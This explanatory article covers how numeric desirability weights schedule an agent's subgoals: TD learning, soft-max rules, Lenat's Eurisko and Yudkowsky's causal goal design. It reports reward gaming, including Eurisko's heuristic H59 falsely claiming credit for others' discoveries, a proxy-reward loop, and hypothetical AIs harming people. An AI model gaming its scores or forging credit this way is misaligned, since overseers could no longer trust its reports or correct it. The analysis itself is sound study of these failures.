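# Reward-based scheduling of instrumental subgoals: how desirability weights decide what an agent pursues

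## How a number attached to a subgoal decides what an agent does

Reward-based scheduling of instrumental subgoals is a way for an agent to decide what to work on next. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program with a goal it can't reach in one step. Several subgoals would bring it closer to that goal, or seem to, but it can work on only one at a time. In many artificial designs, and in brains according to some accounts, each subgoal has a number, and the agent chooses by comparing the numbers.

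Researchers have used numbers attached to subgoals to decide what an agent does in programs that otherwise have little in common, from a 1983 discovery program to the language models that now carry out long tasks on a computer. The agent doesn't have to reconsider its whole plan at every choice, but it relies on a number that may be out of date or may have been wrong from the start.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) distinguishes terminal goals, which are ends in themselves, from instrumental goals, which are means to an end. For a traveller visiting a friend, getting a train ticket is an instrumental goal, and seeing the friend may be a terminal one. Behaviour alone often doesn't show which kind of goal someone is pursuing, since a person who swims every morning may love the water or may be following a doctor's orders. A subgoal's desirability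 weight is the number an agent consults when it picks a subgoal, and the scheduling rule is the procedure that turns these weights into a choice.

### Where the number comes from

A small example shows most of the mechanism. An agent stands at a starting point. A locked chest five steps to the east holds a treasure worth 10, and its key lies on the path, two steps from the start. A coin worth 2 lies one step to the west. A trip ends at the chest or the coin, and then the agent and all the objects return to their starting places. The key's only use is to open the chest, so fetching it is a purely instrumental subgoal.

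The key's weight can be assigned, derived or learned. A designer can assign it by hand, for example choosing 6 because that seems about right against a coin worth 2. An assigned weight works from the start and needs no computation, but experience doesn't correct it. An agent with a map can derive the weight by looking ahead, finding that the key opens the chest, and working out what the treasure is worth from the agent's current position. An agent without a map can learn the weight by making trips and moving the number a little towards the reward from each trip. Many systems combine these methods, for instance by starting with a designer's guess and correcting it from experience.

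The usual terms for derived and learned weights come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn by trial and error. Reward is the signal given at a step, and the learning process works to increase its total. A state is the situation the agent is in, and a policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Value is a prediction of the total reward the agent will receive from a state onwards if it follows a given policy, usually with later reward counted for less.

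The discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, does the counting for less. A reward that is k steps away counts at γ^k of its face value. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes value in the standard recursive form: the value of a state is the reward there plus γ times the value of the state that comes next, averaged over what the policy may do and where the world may lead. With γ at 0.9, the treasure is worth 10 × 0.9⁵ from the start, or 5.90. The coin is worth 2 × 0.9, or 1.80. The agent goes for the key. (Another common convention leaves the last move undiscounted, which gives 6.56 and 2 and the same ranking.)

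The 5.90 depends on the treasure, the discount factor, and the agent's own follow-through. If the discount factor falls below about 0.67, the coin becomes the better choice, even though the treasure hasn't changed. The coin is also better if, at every step east, the agent has one chance in four of giving up and getting nothing, because setting out for the key is then worth only 10 × (0.9 × 0.75)⁵, or 1.40. A value is always calculated for a particular policy, so it should change when the policy changes.

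### From weights to a choice

The simplest scheduling rule is to pursue the subgoal with the highest weight. Only the ranking matters, so a subgoal weighted 5.90 beats one weighted 1.80 just as one weighted 1.81 would. An error in a weight therefore has no effect on behaviour until it is large enough to change which subgoal ranks first, so someone who watches only the agent's behaviour can't detect the error before the agent switches subgoals.

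Other rules choose probabilistically, and a subgoal's chance of being picked rises with its weight. The most common is the soft-max rule, which raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each weight, then divides each result by the total to get that subgoal's probability. With weights of 5.90 and 1.80, the agent goes for the key about 98 times in 100. With weights of 2.95 and 1.80, it would do so about 76 times in 100. Designers often divide all the weights by a constant called the temperature first, and a high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. A cruder rule picks the subgoal with the highest weight most of the time and occasionally picks one at random. The randomness allows exploration, since an agent that never tries the second-best option can't find out whether that option's weight is too low.

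An agent's behavior also depends on when the scheduling rule runs. If it runs at every step, the agent can turn back halfway to the chest. If it runs only when a subgoal is complete, the agent needs a separate policy for completing the subgoal, and it keeps pursuing that subgoal even if new information counts against it. Gershman's design alternates between choosing a goal and pursuing it, so the agent has a much smaller space to search once it has chosen a goal. Gershman concedes that such an agent may persist with a poor goal, but notes that people do too and that persistence may even help when many goals compete and rewards are rare.

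The weight also doesn't have to be a value. In the setting that Gershman studies, the agent selects its own goal and receives a reward of 1 on reaching it. The chest and the coin then give the same reward, so the chest is worth 0.59 from five steps away and the coin 0.90 from one step, and an agent that goes by value repeatedly picks the nearest goal. Gershman proposes weighting goals by expected prediction error instead, which is the true value of pursuing a goal minus the agent's current estimate of that value. A goal that the agent already knows how to reach gets a weight of zero, while one that will turn out better than the agent estimates gets a positive weight. Gershman links this to hedonic adaptation, people's rapid loss of interest in things that once pleased them. In the same world, an agent that always picks the goal with the highest weight can keep fetching one coin or keep moving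 on to new goals, depending on which number is used as the weight.

### How value spreads backward from a reward

An agent that learns its weights must connect each reward to the earlier decisions that led to it. For example, it finds the treasure when it reaches the chest, but the decision that led there came five steps earlier. Sutton's 1988 paper *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* gave a general account of temporal-difference methods, which address this problem. They compare each prediction with the next one, whereas conventional methods wait for the outcome and compare each earlier prediction with it. Sutton names Samuel's checkers-playing program among the precedents.

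With reward attached to states, the basic update is:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ R(s) + γ V(s′) − V(s) ]

Here V(s) is the stored weight of the state the agent is leaving, and R(s) is the reward it found there. V(s′) is the stored weight of the state it has just entered, which γ discounts by one step. R(s) + γV(s′) is a new estimate of V(s), with the advantage that it includes a step of real experience. The bracket, which is the new estimate minus the old one, is the temporal-difference error. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of the error the agent corrects at each update. The trip ends at the chest, so the next-state term is zero there.

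Suppose every weight starts at zero, α is 0.5, and a trainer leads the agent along the eastern path each time. The weights then change as follows.

| After trip | Start | Step 1 | Key | Step 3 | Step 4 | Chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.01 | 4.50 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.21 | 1.37 | 4.05 | 7.31 | 9.69 |
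| 6 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 2.51 | 5.32 | 8.02 | 9.84 |
| In the limit | 5.90 | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |

On the first trip, only the chest gains weight. On the second, the step before the chest gains some, because the agent now moves from there into a state with a weight of 5. The key first gains weight on the fourth trip, and the start on the sixth. Nobody has told the agent that the key matters, so the key's weight comes entirely from the states that follow it.

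The weight at the start rises slowly, though, and passes the coin's 1.80 only on the tenth trip. Without the trainer, the agent might never make a tenth trip. An agent that takes the highest weight and happens to find the coin first will keep taking the coin. Longer paths make this problem worse, so designers are often tempted to add a reward for progress along the way.

### What the comparison with value captures

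Desirability weights can be thought of as values, and the field often treats them that way. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, observe that reinforcement-learning models in practice tend to treat highly rewarding states as end goals and high-value states as subgoals. In the example, the chest is the end goal, and the key, which has no reward but a value of 7.29, is the subgoal. The comparison correctly implies that a subgoal's weight should come from what it leads to, and should fall when the value of what it leads to falls.

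*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* distinguishes what an agent pursues from the signal that trains it. The essay considers systems that learn a model of the world and plan with it. It divides such a system into an agent that plans according to its desires and a simple updater that edits those desires to match the rewards that arrive. If the agent attaches 10 points of desire to an outcome and the outcome brings a reward of −5, the updater lowers the desire. The updater does not understand the world and uses rules of thumb, such as changing the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at the time. The updating stops once the desires predict the rewards correctly.

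The essay concludes that a planning agent of this kind is generally trying to do something other than maximize its reward signal. The argument is based on how the agent's parts fit together and has no experiment behind it, but the chest example supports it in a simple case. The agent walks east because the stored number for walking east is higher. It might have a concept of reward, and might even come to want reward for its own sake, but the mechanism requires neither.

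The most important limit is that an agent does not receive a subgoal's value as reward when it reaches the subgoal. The key has a value of 7.29, but the agent receives zero reward for reaching it. Once the weights have settled, the error on leaving the key is also zero: 0 + 0.9 × 8.10 − 7.29 = 0. A subgoal's reward can even be negative, as in a three-state world described by Marklund and colleagues. The intermediate state has a reward of −1 but a high value, because the only way to the large reward runs through it.

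A designer who forgets this and uses values as rewards counts the same treasure many times. The agent would collect 6.56, 7.29, 8.10, 9.00 and 10.00 on its way east, nearly 41 in total for a treasure worth 10. It would also have a reason to linger anywhere it could collect twice. Marklund and colleagues prove that in their three-state world, mixing even a little value into the reward can produce the worst possible behaviour.

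A number that a designer assigns also fits the comparison poorly, because it predicts nothing in particular and so no outcome could show it to be wrong. It may still work well as a weight. A value also holds for only one reward function. Amir and colleagues give the example of a rat in a maze that prefers the paths to food when it is hungry and the paths to water when it is thirsty. The weights it learned for food do little to help it find water, though the maze is the same. They also cite theoretical work suggesting that reward and value cannot fully express every meaningful goal. If so, some terminal goals have no value function from which to take a subgoal's weight.

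### Stored weights and recomputed weights

Suppose someone empties the chest, and the agent keeps a single stored weight for fetching the key, 5.90, which it moves halfway towards the reward from each trip. The first trip brings nothing, so the weight falls to 2.95. That is still more than the coin's 1.80, so the agent goes for the key again. The second trip also brings nothing, and the weight falls to 1.48, so the agent turns to the coin after two wasted trips.

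The number of trips the agent wastes depends on its step size. An agent that corrects a tenth of the error each time wastes twelve trips, while one that corrects the whole error wastes only one. But the large step size that helps an agent adapt to a lasting change also makes it overreact to chance. If the chest holds the treasure nine times in ten, going for the key is still worth 5.31, yet the agent that corrects the whole error gives up on the key after the first empty chest and takes coins from then on.

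The temporal-difference learner from the table does worse. Lower values spread back along the path at the same pace as higher ones, one step per trip. With α at 0.5, the weight at the start does not change for the first five trips, and the agent makes thirteen trips before it switches. This test is unfavorable to temporal-difference methods. On tasks involving chance, they have usually learned faster in practice than methods that wait for the outcome, and some versions keep a fading record of recent states and update all of them together.

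An agent that recomputes its weights from a correct model has no lag. Once the model includes the empty chest, the next calculation gives the key a weight of 0 and the coin a weight of 1.80, so the agent goes west. If the theft happened out of sight, the model is wrong, and this agent also walks to the chest once, but it needs only one look to correct the weights.

An agent stores weights because recomputing them takes time, which grows exponentially with the depth of the search. If the agent has three possible moves at every step, a search five steps deep covers 243 paths, ten steps deep covers 59,049, and twenty steps deep covers about 3.5 billion. Using stored weights takes only one look-up per option. Errors in the agent's model also accumulate over long calculations, so a deeper search through a poor model may give a worse answer than a number learned from experience. A common compromise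 is to search a few steps ahead and use stored values where the search stops, much as a chess player reads a few moves deep and then judges the position by feel. This shortens the lag in the stored part but does not remove it.

### Drift and gaming

The key's weight drifted, which is the simplest way a weight can go wrong. A weight drifts when it stops matching the subgoal's real contribution to the terminal goal, without anything exploiting the mismatch. In this case, the chest changed and the weight adjusted late. If a designer had set the weight to 6 by hand, it would have stayed at 6, and the agent would have kept visiting the empty chest for as long as it ran.

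A stored weight can also end up too low. After the second wasted trip the weight is 1.48, and an agent that always takes the highest weight stops going east. If the owner then refills the chest, fetching the key is really worth 5.90 again, but the weight stays at 1.48 because the agent gets no new outcomes to learn from. A soft-max agent can still correct the weight because it keeps making some trips. At 1.48 against 1.80 it goes for the key 42 times in 100, and this never falls below about 14 in 100, however many empty chests it finds. On those trips it forgoes the coins it could have fetched instead.

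Gaming, by contrast, means raising a weight, or collecting the reward tied to a subgoal, without making the contribution that the weight or reward was meant to measure. Suppose the designer, impatient with those ten slow trips, gives the agent a reward of 3 whenever it picks up the key. This is a proxy reward, the reward actually used in training, which may differ from what the designer wants. Suppose the agent can also drop the key and pick it up again in two steps. Counted from the moment the agent picks up the key, carrying it to a full chest is worth 3 + 7.29, or 10.29, while dropping it and picking it up forever is worth 3 / (1 − 0.81), or 15.79. The agent therefore keeps dropping the key and picking it up, and never collects the treasure. Any reward above 1.71 for picking up the key has this effect.

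Experience corrects drift as long as the agent keeps having the relevant experience, but it does not correct this loop. The key's high weight is now an accurate prediction of the reward the agent will collect, so the temporal-difference error is zero and the weight stays the same. Better learning only gets the agent to the loop sooner. The fault is in the reward, and someone other than the agent has to notice it.

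An agent that can change its own numbers doesn't even have to pick up the key. Gershman raises this problem for agents that choose their own rewards, and asks what would stop one from declaring every state infinitely rewarding. He therefore makes resistance to self-deception one of his tests of a good rule for choosing goals. A milder case is a program that can rewrite the weights it uses to schedule its work. If the program always pursues the subgoal with the highest weight, raising a useless subgoal's weight to 5.91 is enough to make it pursue that subgoal instead of the key.

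## Eurisko: a program that ranked its own ideas, and a rule that cheated the ranking

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, built Eurisko, a program that could rewrite the numbers it used to schedule its own work. He began planning it in 1976. His earlier program, AM, had rediscovered parts of arithmetic and then stopped producing good ideas, apparently because its heuristics (the rules of thumb that guided its search) stayed the same while its subject grew. Lenat wanted Eurisko to discover new heuristics as well as new concepts. *EURISKO* (1983) describes how the program worked and what it found in eight fields, including set theory, circuit design and a war game fought with spaceships.

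### Units, agendas and three loops

Eurisko kept its knowledge in units, which were records with named fields called slots. The unit for set union, for example, had one slot for the categories it belonged to and another, called Worth, that held 650 on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Heuristics, kinds of slot and the program's control loop were also units, so a heuristic could change another heuristic the same way it changed a concept from set theory.

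Such changes helped only if they usually produced something meaningful. Lenat's early heuristics were large blocks of code, and the versions the program made by altering them were terrible. Over six years he spread the code across more and more specialized slots, until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3. With pieces that small, altered heuristics often worked.

The program ran three nested loops, each of which selected something, carried it out and reviewed the result. The outer loop chose a topic, such as number theory or games, and stayed with it for anywhere from minutes to, rarely, days of computing time. The middle loop chose a task within the topic, such as finding examples of prime palindromes. The inner loop chose a heuristic to apply to the task, which was supposed to take about a minute. Each topic had its own agenda, a list of tasks ordered by rating. Lenat wanted the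 program to stay with a topic through dull stretches, because a researcher who leaves a field whenever progress slows will make only superficial discoveries.

A task here is an instrumental subgoal, and its rating is a desirability weight. After one check, the scheduler takes the task with the highest rating.

### How the program selected a task

Each task had a list of reasons for doing it. Before starting the task at the top of the agenda, the program re-evaluated those reasons and updated the task's rating. If the new rating was lower than the second task's, the program moved the task down the agenda to match and repeated the check with the new top task. It started the first task that stayed at the top after this check.

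Suppose three tasks have ratings of 800, 750 and 700. The program re-evaluates the first, and its rating drops to 600, so it goes back below the other two. The second drops to 720, still above 700, so the program works on it without re-evaluating the third. This saves computing time, and it picks the right task as long as re-evaluation can only lower a rating. Lenat argues that this is almost always true, because reasons often become outdated while a task waits, whereas new ones rarely appear at the moment of choosing. If a waiting task's reasons had become stronger, the program would pass it over, much as the agent in the chest example never finds out that the owner has refilled the chest.

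Ratings could also rise in the review after a task. When a task failed, the program usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible, and their success then raised its priority. Lenat's (1981) log of a run on 24 March 1981 includes a simple case of one task waiting for another. The program started a task rated 825, to find examples of perfect squares, and got stuck because it had no worked examples of squaring. It next ran a task rated 924 to produce some, and produced 200. The first task then ran again with a rating of 512 and found 200 perfect squares.

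Later in the log, the program recorded the same conjecture about a heuristic named H5 six times in a row, in the same words. The conjecture was that some of H5's specializations were valuable but most were trash, so it was worth looking for more specialized versions. The task of finding them had a rating of 1,000, based on the first of these conjectures "and 15 other reasons". A similar task for another heuristic, H1, had a rating of 709, based on one conjecture. If the program counted every repetition as a separate reason, it raised the weight of the H5 task without learning anything new.

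### Where Worth came in

In Lenat's 1983 description, Worth played only a small part in scheduling. Task ratings determined what the program worked on. Once it had a task, the program collected the heuristics that might be relevant and sometimes had to decide which to run first. Other things being equal, it preferred heuristics that were more specific, ran faster, asked the user fewer questions, had a higher Worth or were older.

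But Eurisko also used Worth in rating tasks. During the 1981 run, the program printed the code of a variant of H1. That code sets the rating of a new task with a function named AverageWorths, which takes the unit under study and H1 itself as inputs.

In the same run, the program made six variants of H1, each by altering one slot, and then created tasks to find applications for them. The tasks for five of the variants were rated 705 or 706. For the sixth, H1-5, the program had lowered the Worth slot from 711 to 535, and the task was rated 618. The Worth was 176 lower than that of the variant made just after it, and the rating was 88 lower, which is exactly half, as expected if the rating is the average of two Worths. When the program returned to the variants soon afterwards, it went through the other five and moved on to H5 without going back to H1-5.

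H1-5 had a lower number only because the program was altering slots that it picked at random, and Worth was one of them.

### Worth and MyWorth

Each unit in Eurisko represented something in the field under study and was also a piece of data in the program, so Lenat used two numbers. Worth recorded how useful the thing was in its field. MyWorth recorded how useful the unit had been to Eurisko, based on factors such as how little computing time it had wasted and how many interesting analogies the program had built with it.

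The energy gun, a weapon in the game Traveller, shows how Worth and MyWorth can differ. Each Traveller player spends a trillion credits designing a fleet of spaceships. Lenat added 146 units to Eurisko by hand to describe the game, including one for the energy gun. That unit's Worth and MyWorth both started at 500. After many simulated battles, its Worth had fallen to 100 and its MyWorth to 400.

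The energy gun's Worth fell because a ship could carry enough armour to make it invulnerable to energy guns. Once the simulations showed this, almost all the ships had that armour, and those with energy guns tended to lose. The gun's MyWorth fell because the program had spent time looking for analogies between it and other weapons and had found little of use. With a single number, the program would have confused how well a weapon fights with how useful it is to study, although studying a weapon that loses every battle may still lead to a better one.

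Even an accurate Worth applied only to a particular way of playing. The tournament rules changed for 1982, and most of the ships in Eurisko's fleet that year were fast and had no armour. A Worth learned when nearly every ship was armoured could easily have been out of date by then. The number also didn't show why it had fallen. The energy gun's failures led Eurisko to the heuristic that a weapon which can't hit anything at one of the ranges probably isn't worth having in large numbers. Lenat considers this a good rule, but range wasn't the energy gun's main problem.

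### The heuristic that claimed other heuristics' discoveries

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko created, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement and at first couldn't understand what made it so good. After monitoring it carefully, he realized that whenever the program made a new conjecture with a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of its discoverers.

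The journalist George Johnson (1984) gives a slightly different version in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. In his account, a heuristic searched the new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its own name in their MyCreator slots, which recorded the person or heuristic that had made each concept. In both versions, the heuristic did no useful work and got credit for other heuristics' work.

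Giving credit to discoverers is a reasonable way to learn weights. A heuristic that has helped to produce several good conjectures will probably help to produce more, so its Worth should go up. The code in the 1981 log does something similar, attaching a note to each task H1 creates that credits H1. But the method works only if the credited heuristics really made the discoveries. H59 gamed it by adding its own name to conjectures, so other heuristics' successes counted in its favour. This kept its Worth high, and further experience did not correct the number.

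Eurisko made many heuristics by altering old ones and favoured those with a high Worth. This process would favour any heuristic that happened to write its name where doing so raised its Worth, even without anything like an intention to cheat.

Lenat doesn't report how much computing time H59 wasted, but the false Worth it got from a forged record of success could also have moved it up the agenda. If the program had rated a task to find applications for H59 the way it rated those for H1's variants in the 1981 run, the rating would have been about 850 instead of 706.

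### Why ordinary safeguards failed

The natural fix is to check that a heuristic really took part in a discovery before raising its Worth, but in Eurisko that check would have been more code to which the heuristics had full access. A heuristic that disabled the check would score as well as one that falsely added its name to discoveries, so the program would keep it too. A second check to protect the first would have the same weakness. Lenat found this type of trick particularly difficult to prevent.

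In the end, Lenat moved a little of the code into a protected layer, or "meta-level", which Eurisko's heuristics had no way of changing. Heuristics could still alter concepts and one another, but not a safeguard inside the protected layer. The restriction probably took little away from Eurisko. Lenat had originally wanted it to improve its own control code, but by his account every attempt had led to bugs.

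The layer protected the safeguard but did not make Worth a better measure of usefulness. If a heuristic produced many trivial conjectures and the program mistakenly rated them highly, the heuristic would pass a check on authorship because it had in fact produced them, and its Worth would still rise. Deriving weights only from predicted consequences is a different remedy, since adding a name to a finished discovery has no useful consequences to predict.

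### A rule that fell under its own sentence

Eurisko did sometimes catch its own mistakes. It once generalized a successful heuristic, H12, by replacing an "and" in its conditions with an "or". The new version passed the first, quick test of relevance much more often but was truly relevant no more often than the original. The program deleted it and wrote several rules, any of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Most of the new rules were likely to be wrong or too extreme, so the program followed each one only with some probability and kept detailed records of how the rule performed. The rule about "and" and "or" became permanent, as did a variant of one of the others. These records were accurate, so the program could use them to tell good rules from bad ones.

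On another occasion, an experiment that Lenat calls "daring but ill-advised" produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. The heuristic was itself machine-made and happened to be one of the first that Eurisko chose to delete.

Lenat attributes this to luck. If the rule had come last on its own deletion list, it could have first removed every other heuristic that the program had discovered. *EURISKO and RLL paragraphs for NLM cannibalization* (1980), a description of the project from Lenat's files, had already given the example of a rule that destroys any unit requiring too many running statistics, and noted that the rule might eventually apply to itself.

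### How good the evidence is

The story of H59 depends on Lenat's own account. Johnson's version isn't independent, because Johnson interviewed Lenat and used his papers. Lenat had no obvious reason to invent a bug, although a program clever enough to cheat would reflect well on him. The mechanism is at least simple, and it fits the 1981 log, in which Worth is an ordinary slot that the program edits and credit is a name in a list.

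Lenat's larger claims need more caution. The best known is that fleets designed by Eurisko won the national Traveller tournament in 1981 and again in 1982. By the time he wrote the paper, the program had spent 1,300 hours of computing time on the game. About every 12 hours, Lenat reviewed the results, removed heuristics he thought invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He divides the credit for the win 60/40 between himself and the program, and adds that neither could have won alone. Because the surviving heuristics had passed Lenat's review as well as won simulated battles, we can't tell from the tournaments how well the program would have done using only its own numbers.

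Many of the winning ideas exploited loopholes. Under the game's rules, a hit on the crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, so the ship could fight on as before. Unlike H59's trick, this wasn't gaming the system, because the goal was to win. But a search that is good at finding gaps in a hundred pages of game rules is likely to find gaps in its own scoring rules.

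Lenat himself reports weaker results in mathematics. In about 500 hours, Eurisko considered a thousand new concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, a judgment that people later confirmed. Eleven were valuable new heuristics, but none was a powerful one specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat and Brown concede in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that learning new heuristics was much harder than anyone had first realized. Later sceptics, mostly in online discussions, have argued that parts of the tournament story don't fit the printed rules of Traveller, though they too rely partly on memory.

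For four decades, nobody outside Lenat's circle could check any of this against the program, because he kept the source code private and later said he had no copy. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame (2023) describes finding the code in a public archive of Stanford's old computer files, where a password had protected Lenat's directory until his death. Another programmer, seveno4, then got Eurisko running with almost no changes on a modern revival of Interlisp, the language Lenat had used. seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for compiling and starting the program.

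Neither White_Flame nor seveno4 reports a run that reproduced H59 or a winning fleet. Someone could now look in the code for the step that raises the Worth of a conjecture's named discoverer, then add a heuristic that puts its own name on other heuristics' conjectures and see how much its Worth rises. Even if it didn't rise, H59 could still have worked in Lenat's runs, because the recovered files come from his Stanford account, and he ran the fleet designs on Xerox machines, where he may have used a different version.

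## Creating Friendly AI: a design in which subgoals have no value of their own

Lenat stopped H59 by moving part of Eurisko's code to where its heuristics couldn't change it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought this would work for any AI in its early stages but couldn't last in one meant to improve its own goal system. In 2001 he proposed a design for such an AI in which subgoals have no separate number, like Worth, that a stray rule could raise. A subgoal's weight is a prediction of how much it will help achieve the terminal goal, so the subgoal loses its weight if the AI no longer predicts that it will help.

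### Desirability that flows backward

Yudkowsky uses "supergoal" for a terminal goal and "desirability" for a subgoal's weight. In his "causal goal system," desirability flows backward from the supergoal along predicted causal links. If A is desirable and the agent predicts that B will lead to A, then B gets some of A's desirability. B keeps it only while A stays desirable and the agent still expects B to lead to A.

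In his first worked example, doing A has a desirability of 23.75 and not doing it has a desirability of 8.94. The agent therefore does A, and A can pass back the difference, 14.81. An event E with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A gets a weight of 0.83 × 14.81, or 12.29. Suppose one of the goals that A serves then becomes less desirable, so that doing A is worth only 19. The difference falls to 10.06, and E's weight falls to 8.35 without anyone editing it, even though E is still just as likely to lead to A.

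The agent subtracts what would happen anyway, so it gives weight only to causes. Umbrellas are a good sign of rain, but a farmer who wants rain gains nothing by handing them out, because that does not make rain more likely.

Yudkowsky defines a cleanly causal goal system as one that we can view as containing only decisions, supergoals and beliefs. In such a system, a subgoal is a belief that one event leads to another, and it is desirable only to the degree that the agent expects it to lead to a supergoal. Changing what the agent works on therefore requires changing either its beliefs or its supergoals.

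### Two good links and a bad chain

If C normally leads to B, and B normally leads to A, then C usually leads to A. But Yudkowsky points out that most instances of C can lead to B, and most instances of B to A, without any instance of C leading to A. In that case, B should get desirability from A, but C should get none from B.

In the locked chest example from earlier, ignoring discounting, suppose a badly cut copy of the key hangs on a hook near the start. On 90 of every 100 trips where the agent has held a key, it had the original, which always opens the chest. On the other 10 it had the copy, which never does. Holding a key therefore leads to the treasure with probability 0.9. Reaching for the hook leads to holding a key with probability 0.95, since the agent sometimes drops the copy through the floorboards. If the agent multiplies the two probabilities, it gets 0.855, and with a treasure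 worth 10 it gives reaching for the hook a weight of 8.55, when the correct weight is 0 because the copy never opens the chest.

Since the agent can't open the chest without a key, the correct calculation is:

P(treasure | hook) = P(key | hook) × P(treasure | key and hook) = 0.95 × 0 = 0

The agent used P(treasure | key), which is 0.9, when it should have used P(treasure | key and hook), which is 0. The 0.9 is an average over every way of getting a key, so it doesn't show that the hook is an exception.

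Yudkowsky attributes the problem to A, B and C being descriptions of categories, which have exceptional members. He expects a capable reasoner either to avoid the false prediction or to correct it soon after it fails. Since desirability in this design is only a kind of prediction, correcting the prediction also corrects the weight. The agent in the example can do this by treating the original key and the copy as separate subgoals. A single weight for "holding a key" cannot be right for both, because holding the original is worth 10 and holding the copy is worth nothing.

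### Why self-improvement stays a subgoal

The terminal goal in Yudkowsky's design is Friendliness, which means roughly helping people without overriding their wishes. Everything else the AI does gets its weight from that goal. He stresses that Friendliness doesn't overrule other goals, because a goal that doesn't lead to Friendliness has no desirability to overrule.

Yudkowsky's main example is self-improvement. The programmers may want a young AI to spend most of its time improving itself, even though it could be helping the people around it. Yudkowsky tells them to ask themselves why they want this. Their reason is that a more capable Friendly AI could do more good later, so they should give the AI that reason as a series of links, from self-improvement to a more effective future AI and from there to future Friendliness. If the future benefit is large enough, the AI will put most of its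 effort into self-improvement without the programmers giving that goal any extra weight. Yudkowsky calls it an incorrect hack to make self-improvement a second terminal goal and weight it above Friendliness.

Suppose, for illustration, that a month of helping people is worth 1, and a more capable AI could later do good worth 100. If a month of self-improvement has a 5 per cent chance of producing that AI, self-improvement has a weight of 5, and the AI works on itself. If the AI then learns that the chance is only 0.5 per cent, the weight falls to 0.5, and it goes back to helping people. An AI with self-improvement as a terminal goal worth 5 would keep working on itself, because that value doesn't depend on the chance of success.

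Yudkowsky thinks there is never a valid reason to turn one of the programmers' subgoals into a terminal goal for the AI. He imagines a traffic-control AI for which congestion is bad in itself. It might start running over pedestrians to speed up traffic, because nothing in its goals makes that bad. In a larger-scale example, an AI whose only goal is to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, turns the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone who might have wanted the answer.

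An AI that can rewrite itself might also choose to give a subgoal value of its own, to save the time spent deriving the subgoal's weight from the terminal goal. Yudkowsky's example is hitting back at an attacker. Making this a reflex might save the AI a millisecond, but the AI would then hit back even when doing so harmed its terminal goal. An AI that judges the change by its present terminal goal would reject it. The trade-off is different for people, whose neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, too slowly to work through a chain of reasons during a fight. The argument assumes that the AI can foresee when the reflex would do harm.

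### What the programmers can tell the AI

A young AI won't understand why some useful subgoals are useful. Curiosity, for example, often produces no results for a long time. The programmers can then tell the AI that curiosity leads to discoveries, which Yudkowsky calls a programmer affirmation. The AI treats the affirmation as evidence, not as a setting for curiosity's weight, and revises the probability that curiosity leads to discoveries using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence.

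In Yudkowsky's example, the AI initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that curiosity leads to discoveries. It expects the programmers to affirm this link 90 per cent of the time if it is real, and once in 10,000 times, by mistake, if it isn't. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, 9,000 contain a true affirmation and 9 contain a false one. Hearing the affirmation therefore raises the AI's confidence in the link to 9,000 / 9,009, or 99.9 per cent. If a discovery is worth 100 and a real link always produces one, curiosity's weight rises from 10 to 99.9.

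Yudkowsky admits that these numbers are arbitrary, and the result depends heavily on how often the AI expects the programmers to affirm a false link. If it expected them to mistakenly affirm one false link in ten, the same affirmation would leave it only 50 per cent confident, and curiosity's weight would be 50. So the programmers have to be accurate about how sure they are. Yudkowsky warns that if one in five of the statements they label "99% certain" turns out to be wrong, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%.

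He also admits that the reasoning is circular, because the AI trusts the programmers partly on their own word that they are reliable. He doesn't think this is fatal, because the AI can check what they say against what happens. But an AI that started out convinced that affirmations were worthless might not change its mind however much the programmers reassured it.

Affirmations are supposed to be temporary. As the AI gains experience, it should confirm, correct or drop the affirmed link between a subgoal and Friendliness. If the programmers can't find an honest chain of reasons that gives a subgoal the strength they want, Yudkowsky lets them affirm, without further explanation, that the subgoal eventually leads to Friendliness. In practice, this is close to assigning a weight by hand. The remaining advantage is that the AI holds the affirmation as a belief, which evidence can still overturn.

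### What failure does to a weight

Yudkowsky's section on Bayesian reinforcement explains how such an agent learns from failure without anything like pain. He imagines an AI that has a camera, a microphone and a monitor, and wants a loud noise, which it values at 100. During a thunderstorm it notices that flashes of light come before loud noises. It becomes 80 per cent confident that flashes cause noises, and expects a flash to work 95 per cent of the time if they do. It can make a flash with its monitor, for which it subtracts 1. After allowing for a small chance of real lightning, it gives flashing the monitor a weight of 74.24.

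The AI flashes the monitor and hears nothing. Out of 100 possible worlds, the hypothesis was true in 80, and in 76 of those the AI would have heard a noise. That leaves 4 worlds in which the hypothesis is true and 20 in which it is false, so the AI's confidence drops to 4 / 24, or about 17 per cent. The weight of flashing falls to 14.68, so a second try is still worthwhile. After another silence, confidence falls to about 1 per cent and the weight to −0.07, so the AI stops.

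Unlike the chest agent, which uses a fixed step size, this AI bases the size of each correction on its prior beliefs. The more reliable it expected a link to be, the faster a failure lowers its confidence in that link. Yudkowsky contrasts this with a system in which desirability spreads by association. Because flashes had come before thunder, that system would treat flashes as desirable in themselves and keep making them, whether or not any noise followed.

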